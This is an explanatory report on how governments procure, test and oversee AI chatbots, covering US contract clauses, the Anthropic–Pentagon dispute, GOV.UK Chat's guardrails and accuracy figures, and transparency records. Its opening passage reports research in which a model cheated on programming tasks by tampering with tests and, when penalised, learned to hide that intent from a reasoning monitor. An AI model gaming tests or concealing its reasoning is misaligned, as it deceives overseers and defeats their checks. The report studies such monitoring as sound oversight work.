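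These hints, however, are simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation group METR used hints that took several steps to work out, and the models almost always wrote out the work. A long calculation of household income is therefore more likely to appear in the log than the influence of a three-word note. The first experiments also used models from early 2025, and the percentages could be quite different for current ones.

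Reasoning logs can still help people notice misconduct. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by tampering with the tests. A second model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, but only 60% when it saw the actions alone. When the researchers penalised the first model for writing down its intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. An agency or vendor should therefore avoid rewarding an agent for reasoning that looks good. However, models seem to struggle to disguise their reasoning when simply asked to. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with instructions such as avoiding a particular word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 61.9% of the time in its final answers, but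 only 2.7% of the time in its reasoning.

The logs also help developers find faults. When Google and three Singaporean agencies tested an agent that helps people apply for social assistance, it often included personal details that the application did not need. Its logged reasoning suggested that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes acted as though it had to pass on all the information it had. Either explanation could be wrong, but a developer can change the instructions to address it and check whether the extra details disappear.

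An alarming line in a reasoning log is a good reason to investigate, but a log without one is poor evidence that nothing went wrong. To find out whether the officer's note influenced the recommendation, the agency can run the claim several times with and without the note, much as the experimenters did with their hints. It can do this only if it has kept the original inputs, the versions of the model and the rules, and the commands the agent sent. For the refusal itself, ordinary software can compare the father's income with the ceiling and record both figures, so that the family can check the reason.

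## How contracts turn guidance into duties for vendors

Suppose an American agency buys the financing chatbot from a company instead of building it. NIST's advice and OMB's memoranda don't bind the company, but its contract does, and an agency can turn guidance into contract terms in four steps:

1. The agency puts a requirement in the solicitation, the document that invites companies to bid. It might ask for proof that the chatbot declines to give medical advice.
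2. Each bidder supplies evidence, such as test results or a model card, which is a developer's summary of how it trained and tested a model.
3. The requirement becomes a term of the contract, often with a duty to report later changes.
4. If the chatbot falls short, the agency can demand a correction, suspend the service or end the contract.

A vendor can meet a requirement to "provide test results" even if the results are bad, unless the contract also sets a passing score, such as 98% on the agency's own questions. A threat to end the contract works only if the agency could manage without the chatbot, and it is not very credible if the vendor holds years of conversations in a format nobody else can read.

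M-25-22, OMB's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, tells agencies to include contract terms that protect them from dependence on one vendor, and to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent.

A draft contract clause shows how voluntary guidance can become a duty. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for the whole federal government, published the draft in March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required vendors to supply, on request, system documentation consistent with NIST's AI risk framework. Vendors would also have had to supply whatever the agency needed for the impact assessment that M-25-21 requires.

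### When the seller did not make the model

The company that signs the contract often knows little about the model. A lab may have trained it, a cloud provider may run it, a software firm may have built the chatbot around it, and a reseller may hold the contract. If the agency asks the reseller which kinds of requests the lab trained the model to refuse, the reseller may have only the public model card.

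Vendors made this objection to a later draft of GSA's clause. In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to the government, says most contractors use a model or build it into a product. These contractors can't guarantee that the model is neutral, stop the lab's staff from reading conversations, or make the lab disclose the model's intermediate steps. The draft also gave contractors 30 days after award to certify whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign laws, information the coalition says labs typically don't give their customers.

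The coalition wanted a safe harbour to protect contractors from liability if they broke the clause because a lab refused to cooperate. The complaint is fair, but this remedy would leave the agency with a requirement that nobody had to meet, and contractors would have less reason to choose labs that cooperate. A better remedy would be to make bidders state before the award what they can't find out. The agency could then prefer a bidder with better access to the lab, or decide that it doesn't need the information.

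### The "unbiased AI" memorandum

OMB's newest memorandum on buying AI, M-26-04, implements an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. In the memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) tells agencies to write two principles into their contracts for LLMs.

The first principle is truth-seeking. A model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is ideological neutrality. A model should be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

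Agencies must request four things from every vendor that bids to supply an LLM:

| Item | What it could tell the chatbot's team |
|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Which uses the developer allows and forbids |
| Model, system or data card | How the developer trained the model, which risks it found, and how the model scored on benchmarks |
| Resources for users | How to set up and use the product properly |
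| A way to give feedback | Where to report answers that violate the principles; a general inbox is enough |

None of these is a test of bias. Many labs already publish the first three for all their customers, so meeting the minimum adds little work for vendors and gives the agency little new evidence.

An agency that wants more documentation can ask what the developer did in training that affects factual accuracy, how its system prompts instruct the model to handle contradictory information, and which outputs its filters block. It can also ask for the methods and results of bias tests, and for details of any training outside the United States or changes made to comply with foreign regulations. If the vendor did not develop the model, the agency can ask which filters or instructions the vendor added. Vought notes that public-facing models, which would include the financing chatbot, may need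 this extra documentation. He advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

Vought writes that when an agency buys through a reseller, its access to information will depend on the developer's willingness to work through that reseller. He leaves agencies to take this into account. If the solicitation names the disclosures as a factor, agencies may also use them to compare bids, which gives resellers a commercial reason to get better answers from developers.

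Agencies should enforce the principles by labeling the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment. An agency can then terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The label may also expose vendors to liability under the False Claims Act, under which a company that knowingly makes a false statement material to a government payment can owe triple damages.

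The requirements have applied to every solicitation for an LLM since 11 December 2025. Agencies should also add them to existing contracts where practicable, before they use an option to extend them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures and create a way for staff to report violations. National security systems are exempt, and so are models that agencies get under a free open-source licence, although agencies should still check those models. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

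### Can an agency measure neutrality?

The administration argues that the public needs to trust the AI its government uses, and that a model with a hidden agenda gives unreliable answers. The executive order cites an AI product that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when generating images. The memorandum's firm requirements, however, cover only LLMs. For image generators, agencies need only use the guidance "where practicable".

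The truth-seeking principle is fairly easy to test on the financing chatbot, because its answers can be checked against the scheme rules. Neutrality is harder to test, but Vought suggests that vendors could use pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask a model for 100 speeches in favour of higher health subsidies and 100 in favour of lower ones. If it writes 96 speeches for higher subsidies and 81 for lower ones, it treats the two sides differently, and the vendor can measure whether a fix closes the gap.

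This method works only for requests that deserve equal treatment. A tester might ask for evidence that a subsidy reduced deaths, and then for evidence that it did not. If good studies support only the first claim, a model that makes both cases equally well will pass the neutrality test but fail the one for truthfulness. Someone has to decide which questions are open, and people with different politics will disagree about that.

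The ban on intentional bias is also hard to enforce. A lopsided score can show that a model leans one way, but not whether the developer intended it, since the lean could come from the model's training text. To end a contract on this ground, an agency would need evidence of the developer's decisions, which the four minimum items are unlikely to contain.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, calls the requirement "unworkable" both technically and contractually, according to *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants governments to test models for bias, but she objects to undefined terms such as "unsolicited ideological content". An administration of any party could define such a term to exclude vendors whose answers it dislikes.

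### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA's clause, 552.239-7001, would have given these principles standard contract wording. GSA published the first full draft on 6 March 2026 as part of an update to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of standing contracts from which agencies order. Vendors objected to the clause's scope, its ban on foreign AI, its broad licence and GSA's informal way of making the rule (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). GSA extended the comment deadline to 3 April and removed the clause from the update. It also left the clause out of the next update, on 4 June (Federal Schedules, *GSA MAS Refresh 32*).

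A heavily revised draft followed on 17 June. GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and issued the final text at the end of September:

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Whenever a contractor supplies or uses AI under a GSA contract | When an LLM processes government data, with two exceptions | When the government buys a product in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
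| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must "maximize" their use of models under US control | Contractors need not pass foreign-control rules down to fully open models or open-source components |
| Bias | "Commercial efforts" to follow the two principles | Must "ensure" that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
| Other companies in the chain | The contractor answers for all of them | Separate duties for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Duties pass down to subcontractors that handle government data |
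| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | A cap that the contracting officer sets | At most 25% of the affected order |

The rows on foreign AI and other companies show that GSA made concessions to industry. A blanket ban on foreign components would have covered much ordinary software, since programmers worldwide contribute to open-source code. GSA still treats open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned parameters but not the training code and data, more strictly than fully open ones. This makes some sense, because outsiders can run an open-weight model but can't inspect how it was trained.

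In the June draft, the government owned everything the model produced, even if the output drew on a contractor's existing documents. The coalition also feared that this could transfer such material to the government without payment. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA's final definition of government-owned outputs excludes the contractor's own data, which includes material it developed independently of the contract, not just what it had beforehand.

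Other changes favoured the government. It can now suspend a model without first citing a performance problem. It can also run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails, increases its bias or makes it less truthful. These reports would help the chatbot's team, which might not otherwise learn that a lab has altered the model. But a reseller can report only what it knows, so the agency should still rerun its own tests.

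The new rule on subcontractors could leave the lab that trained a chatbot's model with no duties under the clause, even though the lab knows most about the model's training. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia, the chipmaker, had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That is a sensible rule for protecting privacy, but if a cloud provider runs the model on its own servers, the lab may never handle government data. The contractor must still use its best efforts to vet the subcontractors it does have.

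The final clause also does not fully match M-26-04. GSA kept most of the truth-seeking principle but removed the explicit ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must still supply documentation and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, even though GSA cut the list of those principles. An agency that relies on the clause alone may therefore not cover neutrality as fully as OMB requires, so cautious agencies will probably add their own wording.

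GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause has been mandatory for new contracts within its scope since 19 October 2026, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA also planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule in a 6 November update. GSA has given no dates for the formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comments.

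### "Any lawful Government purpose"

The March draft would have reduced labs' control over how the government uses their models. A lab normally sells access under an acceptable use policy, which forbids certain uses even where they are legal. The draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the company behind the AI. The clause would have overridden any conflicting terms set by the vendor.

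Labs limit the use of their models in three main ways, and the draft would have affected each differently:

- **Contract terms.** A lab's ban on a lawful use would have had no force against the government.
- **Filters and instructions around the model.** The vendor would have had to remove or change those that blocked lawful requests because of company policy.
- **Refusals learned in training.** These could have stayed, because GSA wrote that the ban on refusals did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights.

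The third point is unclear for a model that had learned to refuse a lawful request. The refusal would still have resulted from the developer's policy, and retraining might have been the only reliable way to change it. The vendor would then have broken one sentence of the clause but been excused by another from retraining the model.

The draft would not have changed the agency's own rules for the financing chatbot. An agency could still tell its chatbot not to give medical advice, because the buyer sets that limit. But it might have lost safeguards it took for granted, such as a vendor's default filter for self-harm content, if the vendor removed them to avoid a breach. The agency would then have had to choose and test a replacement. It could also have agreed different licence terms for a particular order, because the March draft let the parties revise that part of the clause.

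GSA's draft would also have let an agency ignore any part of a vendor's acceptable use policy that forbade something lawful, even though OMB's memorandum M-26-04 requires the agency to ask for that policy.

In June, GSA limited the licence to the purposes and scope of work in the contract. Lawyers disagree about whether it also dropped the ban on refusals. Pullin and colleagues at Jenner & Block write that the broader licence and the ban are both gone. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, list the ban among the provisions that stayed largely the same. If the ban stayed, a lab could have relied on the contract's scope to keep its model out of other work, but not on its own policies to refuse requests within that scope. It is unclear whether the final clause contains the ban.

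### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While GSA was drafting its clause, the same question led to a lawsuit. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the military from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

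Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline based on the later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, ordered it to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

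GSA published its "any lawful Government purpose" draft on the day of the removal order. The timing suggests a common policy but doesn't show that the dispute caused the draft. Letson and colleagues report that GSA had already circulated an early version in January.

Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes and argued that the company's restrictions could compromise military operations. A commander who relies on a model has reason to worry if its maker can decide that a mission falls outside the rules. But "lawful" is a weak limit where legislators have not yet considered what the technology makes possible, and a company may not want to supply a model for a use it believes is dangerous.

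A buyer that dislikes a vendor's terms can normally buy from someone else, but the designation also restricts other defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, many times the value of its contract. Other vendors now know that insisting on their own limits could cost them much more than a single sale.

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation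 by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim and found it reasonable for Hegseth to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he did not give the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant it, because it has reversed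 rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Most government guidance is written on the assumption that the buyer wants more safeguards than the vendor provides, but in this case the buyer wanted fewer. A contract can require either, so an agency's purchasing power makes AI safer only if the agency uses it to ask for safeguards.

### Australia, Britain and Canada

Australia leaves more of the choice to each agency. The Digital Transformation Agency publishes optional AI clauses, some for suppliers that use AI while doing other work and others for suppliers that provide an AI system. A consultant who wants to use an LLM to analyse complaints about the financing chatbot would come under the first kind, and would have to tell the client agency about the AI and remain responsible for the results. A company that builds the chatbot would come under the second kind, which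 covers matters such as testing, human oversight and the use of the agency's data.

These clauses can also secure the vendor's help with the parts of Australia's technical standard that are conditional for bought products. An agency that signs the vendor's ordinary terms may not get the information or cooperation it needs to keep its promise to meet the standard. It should therefore choose its clauses when it decides which criteria apply.

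Britain puts more weight on asking questions before awarding a contract. The Cabinet Office's Procurement Policy Note 017, from February 2025, offers optional questions about whether bidders used AI to write their tenders and whether they will use it to deliver the service. Buyers are not supposed to score the answers about tender writing, so bidders don't lose marks for disclosing that they used AI. Guidelines on buying AI, published in 2020, advise departments to describe the problem they want to solve instead of naming a technology, and to plan for the end of the contract from the start. None of this binds a vendor until a department writes it into the contract. For instance, a department that must publish a transparency record about its chatbot should require the vendor to supply the technical details, because it may struggle to get them later.

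Canada's directive on automated decisions requires a stronger contractual right. If a department uses proprietary software in a system the directive covers, the government must keep the right to access and test that system, and to let outside experts examine it, when needed for an audit, investigation or court case. This right would apply to the subsidy tool but probably not to the chatbot.

Canada wrote the directive in 2019, when departments were more likely to run a vendor's software on their own computers. If the subsidy tool uses a rented model, investigators can feed old applications into it and compare the results, but they can't see how the lab trained it. They may not even be able to test the version that made the disputed recommendation, because the lab could have withdrawn it. To make the right useful, a Canadian department should also require the vendor to keep each version available,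 or at least to give the department enough notice to test a version before the lab withdraws it.

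## Whether government agencies follow the guidance

Most of the public evidence concerns whether agencies publish the required documents. This doesn't show that they build and test safeguards, since an agency could publish a complete transparency record for the financing chatbot without ever testing it. Neither publication nor testing shows that failures have become rarer, because a thoroughly tested chatbot could still mislead as many people as the agency's helpline did. The best accounts of actual testing come from GovTech in Singapore and the Government Digital Service in Britain, which both write guidance and build applications.

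### GovTech's pilot

In *Measuring What Matters*, Jia Yi Goh and colleagues at GovTech describe how they tested two chatbots that agencies were about to release to the public. They first chose the harms that mattered most to a government: undesirable content such as hate speech, specialised advice that people might trust because it came from the state, and political content that could make the public service look partisan. They then divided specialised advice into fields such as law, finance and medicine, so that they could run only the relevant tests on each application. For example, the medical tests would not suit a chatbot that teaches biology, because it has to discuss medical subjects, but a financing chatbot would need them.

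The team wrote 1,600 basic prompts and applied attack templates to them to produce 33,600 harder ones. Each original therefore has 21 variations, which reveal less than 21 new requests would. Testers sent the prompts to the finished chatbots and calculated the share of safe answers. The two chatbots responded quite differently, and using an LLM judge was the best way to recognise refusals from both.

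According to Goh and colleagues, the tests revealed risks early, the developers dealt with them before release, and officials who had worried about attacks became more confident. But the researchers don't report scores from before or after the changes, or say what the developers changed. So although the pilot is good evidence that GovTech tested two real applications, it does little to show that the testing made them safer. Officials' confidence is much weaker evidence of that than scores from a retest would be, and the researchers warn that even a perfect score does not mean zero risk.

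The pilot led GovTech to develop Litmus, a testing service, and Sentinel, a filtering service. GovTech does not appear to have published how many applications use either service, or how many fail Litmus at the first attempt. The failure figure would be more useful, because a test that every application passes first time may be too easy. Better evidence could come from a new public chatbot that gives official information, which GovTech and Singapore's Public Service Division were testing in August 2026, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). They said it would not replace helplines or officers.

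### GOV.UK Chat

Britain has published much more about a single application. GOV.UK Chat answers questions using guidance on the government's main website, much as the financing chatbot uses scheme rules, but it covers everything from visas to tax. The Government Digital Service built the first prototype in July 2023 and widened access in stages:

| Stage | Users | What the team found | What happened next |
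|---|---|---|---|
| Private pilot, late 2023 | 1,000 invited, after internal tests and a trial with a dozen people | Nearly 70% of survey respondents found it useful, but it was not accurate enough and sometimes invented facts | More development and testing |
| Website pilot | 10,136, who asked 23,838 questions | Some people got no answer because of how they phrased their questions | The chatbot began asking users to clarify |
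| App pilot, October 2025 | 641, who asked 2,670 questions in four weeks | Users wanted faster answers | A decision to release it in the GOV.UK app |
| Quiet release, 26 March 2026 | More than 7,800, who asked over 15,000 questions | Performance matched the recent pilot | Official launch on 14 May 2026 |

The team's decision not to launch the chatbot straight after the 2023 pilot is the clearest sign that test results affected the release. Although most users liked the chatbot, the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reported that its answers fell short of the accuracy required for GOV.UK. Some users also dismissed the risk of mistakes because they trusted the GOV.UK name, which makes an error on a government site more dangerous than the same error elsewhere.

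A later delay is harder to interpret. In July 2025 the government planned to add the chatbot to its app later that year, according to MLex's *UK starts trial app for government services* (2025). By December, the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) gave the release date as early 2026. The team may have wanted to do more safety work, or it may have been running late.

When the team did release the chatbot, they gave app users access for seven weeks without advertising it. This let staff watch how a limited number of people used it in real conditions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Australia's technical standard requires this kind of phased release, and the financing chatbot's team could do the same with few resources.

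### How GOV.UK Chat filters questions and answers

GOV.UK Chat filters both users' questions and the model's answers. Ordinary software first rejects any question that contains something in the format of a phone number, email address or bank card number. An LLM checks whether the question is an attempt to get around the chatbot's limits. The application also sorts questions by type, so that a request for personal advice gets a different response from a request for information. Once the model has drafted an answer, another call to an LLM checks it against a list of rules. The developers' documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, says these rules cover topics such as personal data, advice on illegal acts and political rhetoric.

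The team decided to add the output filter in July 2024, after red teaming exposed problems the developers did not think they could solve by rewriting the prompt. Their record of the decision, *Output guardrails* (2024), compares three designs: a separate LLM call for each rule, one call that checks all the rules, and a specially trained model. They chose the single call because it was quicker and cheaper and had done well in tests. They acknowledged that a complicated prompt might fail and that they were working to a deadline. They were willing to let some bad answers through in a closed pilot, and planned to monitor how often the filter blocked good ones.

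This short technical note is better evidence of good practice than most official statements because it links a test to the failure it found and the safeguard that followed. But it doesn't give the finished filter's error rates. Britain's AI Security Institute helped with the red teaming. A minister told Parliament that Anthropic, which supplies the current model, had worked on the guardrails, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

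At the chatbot's launch, the Government Digital Service wrote that the system filters out any personal information that people provide. The official transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes a narrower filter that checks questions for common formats. Names and diagnoses have no fixed format, so a question that contains one can reach the model, and the system stores questions and answers for 12 months. Staff could use the stored conversations to trace a wrong answer long afterwards.

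According to the same record, the LLM that writes the answers also helps check them, although GovTech recommends filters independent of the model. Whatever causes the model to make a mistake may also cause it to miss that mistake when checking.

The team may soon have to redesign the output filter because answers are slow. An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average, and the UK government promises in its *GOV.UK app* roadmap that by March 2027 users will see the first part while the model is still writing the rest. A filter that checks only complete answers would run too late to stop users seeing that first part. The team could check each sentence separately, but the filter might then approve "you do not need to pay" before the model had written the exception.

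### What 90% accuracy means

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published content, and many of the failures are incomplete rather than false. The chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope.

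A 10% failure rate still affects many people. If the first 15,000 questions after the quiet release were all within scope, the chatbot would have answered about 13,200 of them, and about 1,320 of those answers would have fallen short. The published figures don't show how many of these would have been harmful. Some faults are minor, such as a missing link, but omitting a condition for a benefit could cost someone money. Separating ordinary failures from high-stakes ones, as IMDA's method does, would make the 90% figure much more informative.

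During the two later pilots, the guardrails stopped all 508 recorded attempts by users to jailbreak the chatbot. Even if those attempts were independent and typical, the result would be consistent with a true jailbreak success rate of up to 0.6%. The count also excludes any attack that both the filter and the people who reviewed the conversations missed. DSIT acknowledges in its record that the security tests could not guarantee that every attempt would fail.

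User satisfaction is the least certain result. In the app pilot, 73% of respondents found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, but the team analysed only 45 survey responses, so the share who found it useful could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. The 2023 pilot produced almost the same figures from 157 responses. Accuracy improved a good deal without any clear change in how users felt, so satisfaction is not a reliable way for an agency to judge whether its chatbot's answers are correct.

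The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The 2023 version used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while the current one uses Anthropic's far more capable Claude models. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the team also changed almost everything else. The team removed unsuitable pages, divided the rest into smaller sections, ranked current guidance higher and rewrote the system prompt. The Government Digital Service credits both its data scientists and better models, but gives no separate figure for either.

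The AI Playbook can't have contributed much to the project's success, because the Government Digital Service started work on the chatbot about 18 months before publishing the Playbook and had already held back a release before the Playbook came out. The project is evidence that a capable team can do what the guidance recommends. A department with fewer data scientists, working from the Playbook alone, might do much worse.

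### An outside test

In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which helps people on low incomes with tax, put common tax questions to the chatbot. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports mixed results:

- **Bank interest.** Asked whether £5,000 of interest meant filing a tax return, the chatbot correctly said that this was below the £10,000 threshold, and added that other factors could still require a return.
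- **Giving a house to a sister.** It said no capital gains tax would arise. In fact the tax authority generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax.
- **Winter fuel payment.** Someone with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they had to pay it back, and the chatbot began with "No". The answer depends on total income, which could exceed the £35,000 limit if the person had other earnings. The chatbot mentioned the limit further down.

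LITRG found lower accuracy than the official 90%, but it used a much smaller sample and asked only tax questions, so its results don't disprove the official figure. Accuracy could average 90% across all topics and still be lower on tax.

The filters are least likely to catch errors like the answer about the house, which contains no personal data, abuse or political opinion and sounds like official guidance. LITRG noticed it because its staff know tax law. The Government Digital Service uses subject experts from other departments to assess answers, but a chatbot that draws on some 80,000 pages needs a great many of them. LITRG also advises users to take screenshots of the answers, which would help anyone who later had to prove what the chatbot told them.

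The government has published no recent figures to compare with this test. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app* (2026), an update from July, reports that thousands of people are using the chatbot and that the app has been downloaded more than 600,000 times. It gives no new figures for accuracy or failures, so outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot has improved since the launch.

### The asylum tools

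The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses LLMs for much more serious work: helping officials decide asylum claims. One tool summarises asylum interviews, and another answers officials' questions about conditions in the countries applicants have fled. All asylum caseworkers have had the question-answering tool since July 2025 and the summary tool since April 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The group campaigns against the use of AI in immigration decisions and wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, but it bases its findings on ministers' answers and letters and on freedom of information requests.

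In the Home Office's pilot, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, and the evaluators removed them, so caseworkers did not have to deal with them. In live use, a bad summary stays in the file unless somebody notices it. Open Rights Group found that experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July 2026, and that the error rate in these checks was higher than in the pilot.

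The reliability of that comparison depends on how many summaries the experts read. If the tool produced 10,000 summaries and the experts read 0.3% of them, they read 30. Three errors in 30 would suggest an error rate of 10%, but the true rate could be from about 2% to 27%. The checks may therefore be too few to show whether the tool has become worse. They are also too few to show that it is safe, which matters more because the tool affects who gets asylum.

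The expert checks are a form of quality assurance, so Open Rights Group's further claim that the summaries have none is too strong. The group also reports that the Home Office has not published a transparency record for either tool, does not tell applicants when AI has summarised their cases, and has no plans for an independent audit.

The Home Office replies that trained caseworkers make every decision, that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy, and that it monitors performance and will publish new evaluations. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes this reply and adds that the borders inspectorate is considering an investigation. The inspectorate had already found that one of the tools varied in effectiveness and reliability. Human review is a safeguard if caseworkers compare each summary with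 the interview, but those who read the summary instead of the interview are unlikely to notice what it left out.

### British transparency records

Central government departments have had to publish transparency records since February 2024. By May 2025 there were 59 records, up from six a year earlier, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), so the requirement clearly had some effect. However, in November 2025 the minister Ian Murray told Parliament that "over 36" had been published, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). Murray may have used an old figure or counted differently, but without a consistent total the government will struggle to know which records are missing.

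Compliance can't be measured from the number of records alone, because it also depends on how many tools need a record. The UK's National Audit Office found in a 2024 survey that 37% of 87 public bodies had deployed AI and many more were planning to. Some of those systems would not need a record, so the survey doesn't show how many tools do. The UK government's *Working in the open* roadmap set a deadline of the end of 2025 for records of all relevant tools that departments had identified by March 2025. The target left out arm's-length bodies, which deliver many public services, and any tools that departments had failed to identify.

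Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, concluded that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk (HM Treasury, *Treasury Minutes*). In May 2026 the science department told the committee that it had postponed most of its deadlines for acting on the committee's AI recommendations from early 2026 to the autumn or later, mainly because it lacked resources (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary*, 2026). Explaining the slow start, an official who worked on the records told the Open Government Partnership that teams don't submit records just because someone agreed to it in a meeting.

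GOV.UK Chat's own record was out of date in June 2026. The online copy still described a four-week test for at most 2,000 people, after which the team would remove access, although the chatbot had been open to every user of the app for more than two months. The record names the responsible director, describes the filters and explains how the team tests answers, but it gives no test scores. The trial results are on the team's blog, so someone who relied on the record would have underestimated how much testing had been done, as well as how many people could use the chatbot.

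A department may have done good work even if its record is missing or outdated. It is more dangerous to assume that a filter works because the record describes it accurately, since the department may never have measured what the filter catches. It would help if each record included the date of the last test, the number of questions, the score and the version of the model, because a department that had not run a test would have to leave those fields empty.

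### Australian transparency statements

Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, researchers led by the University of Sydney found that many were hard to locate or contained little useful information, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). The Digital Transformation Agency now has a central register, which should make the statements easier to find but won't improve their content.

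A tracker run by the Australian National University saves successive versions of the statements and marks wording that agencies share. It labels several passages in the Digital Transformation Agency's statement as template language and marks others that also appear in the statements of one or two other agencies. If several agencies describe their safeguards in the same words, readers can't tell how any one agency applies them. Shared wording isn't proof of bad practice, though, and a template can help a small agency cover everything it should.

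The Digital Transformation Agency keeps the details of the AI it uses to assess applications in an internal register. The agency's statement names the people responsible for monitoring the system but gives no monitoring results. This may satisfy the policy, under which agencies describe how they monitor AI but need not report what they find.

Central oversight has been slow to develop. Johnson (2026) reported that the government had just dropped a promised advisory body on AI when the audit came out. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) was still planning a separate AI Review Committee and expected to give details mid-year. Without such a body, nobody outside an agency routinely checks whether its statement is true.

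### Canadian and American inventories

Canada's federal AI register listed more than 400 systems when it first appeared in November 2025. It gives the public a better overview than Britain's few dozen records, but officials compiled it from existing sources, so its size is weak evidence of how many departments follow the rules. The impact assessments contain more detail about each system, but they are departments' own answers to a questionnaire. Some of the safeguard questions are about what the department will do, so a reader can't tell from a "yes" whether anyone has done it.

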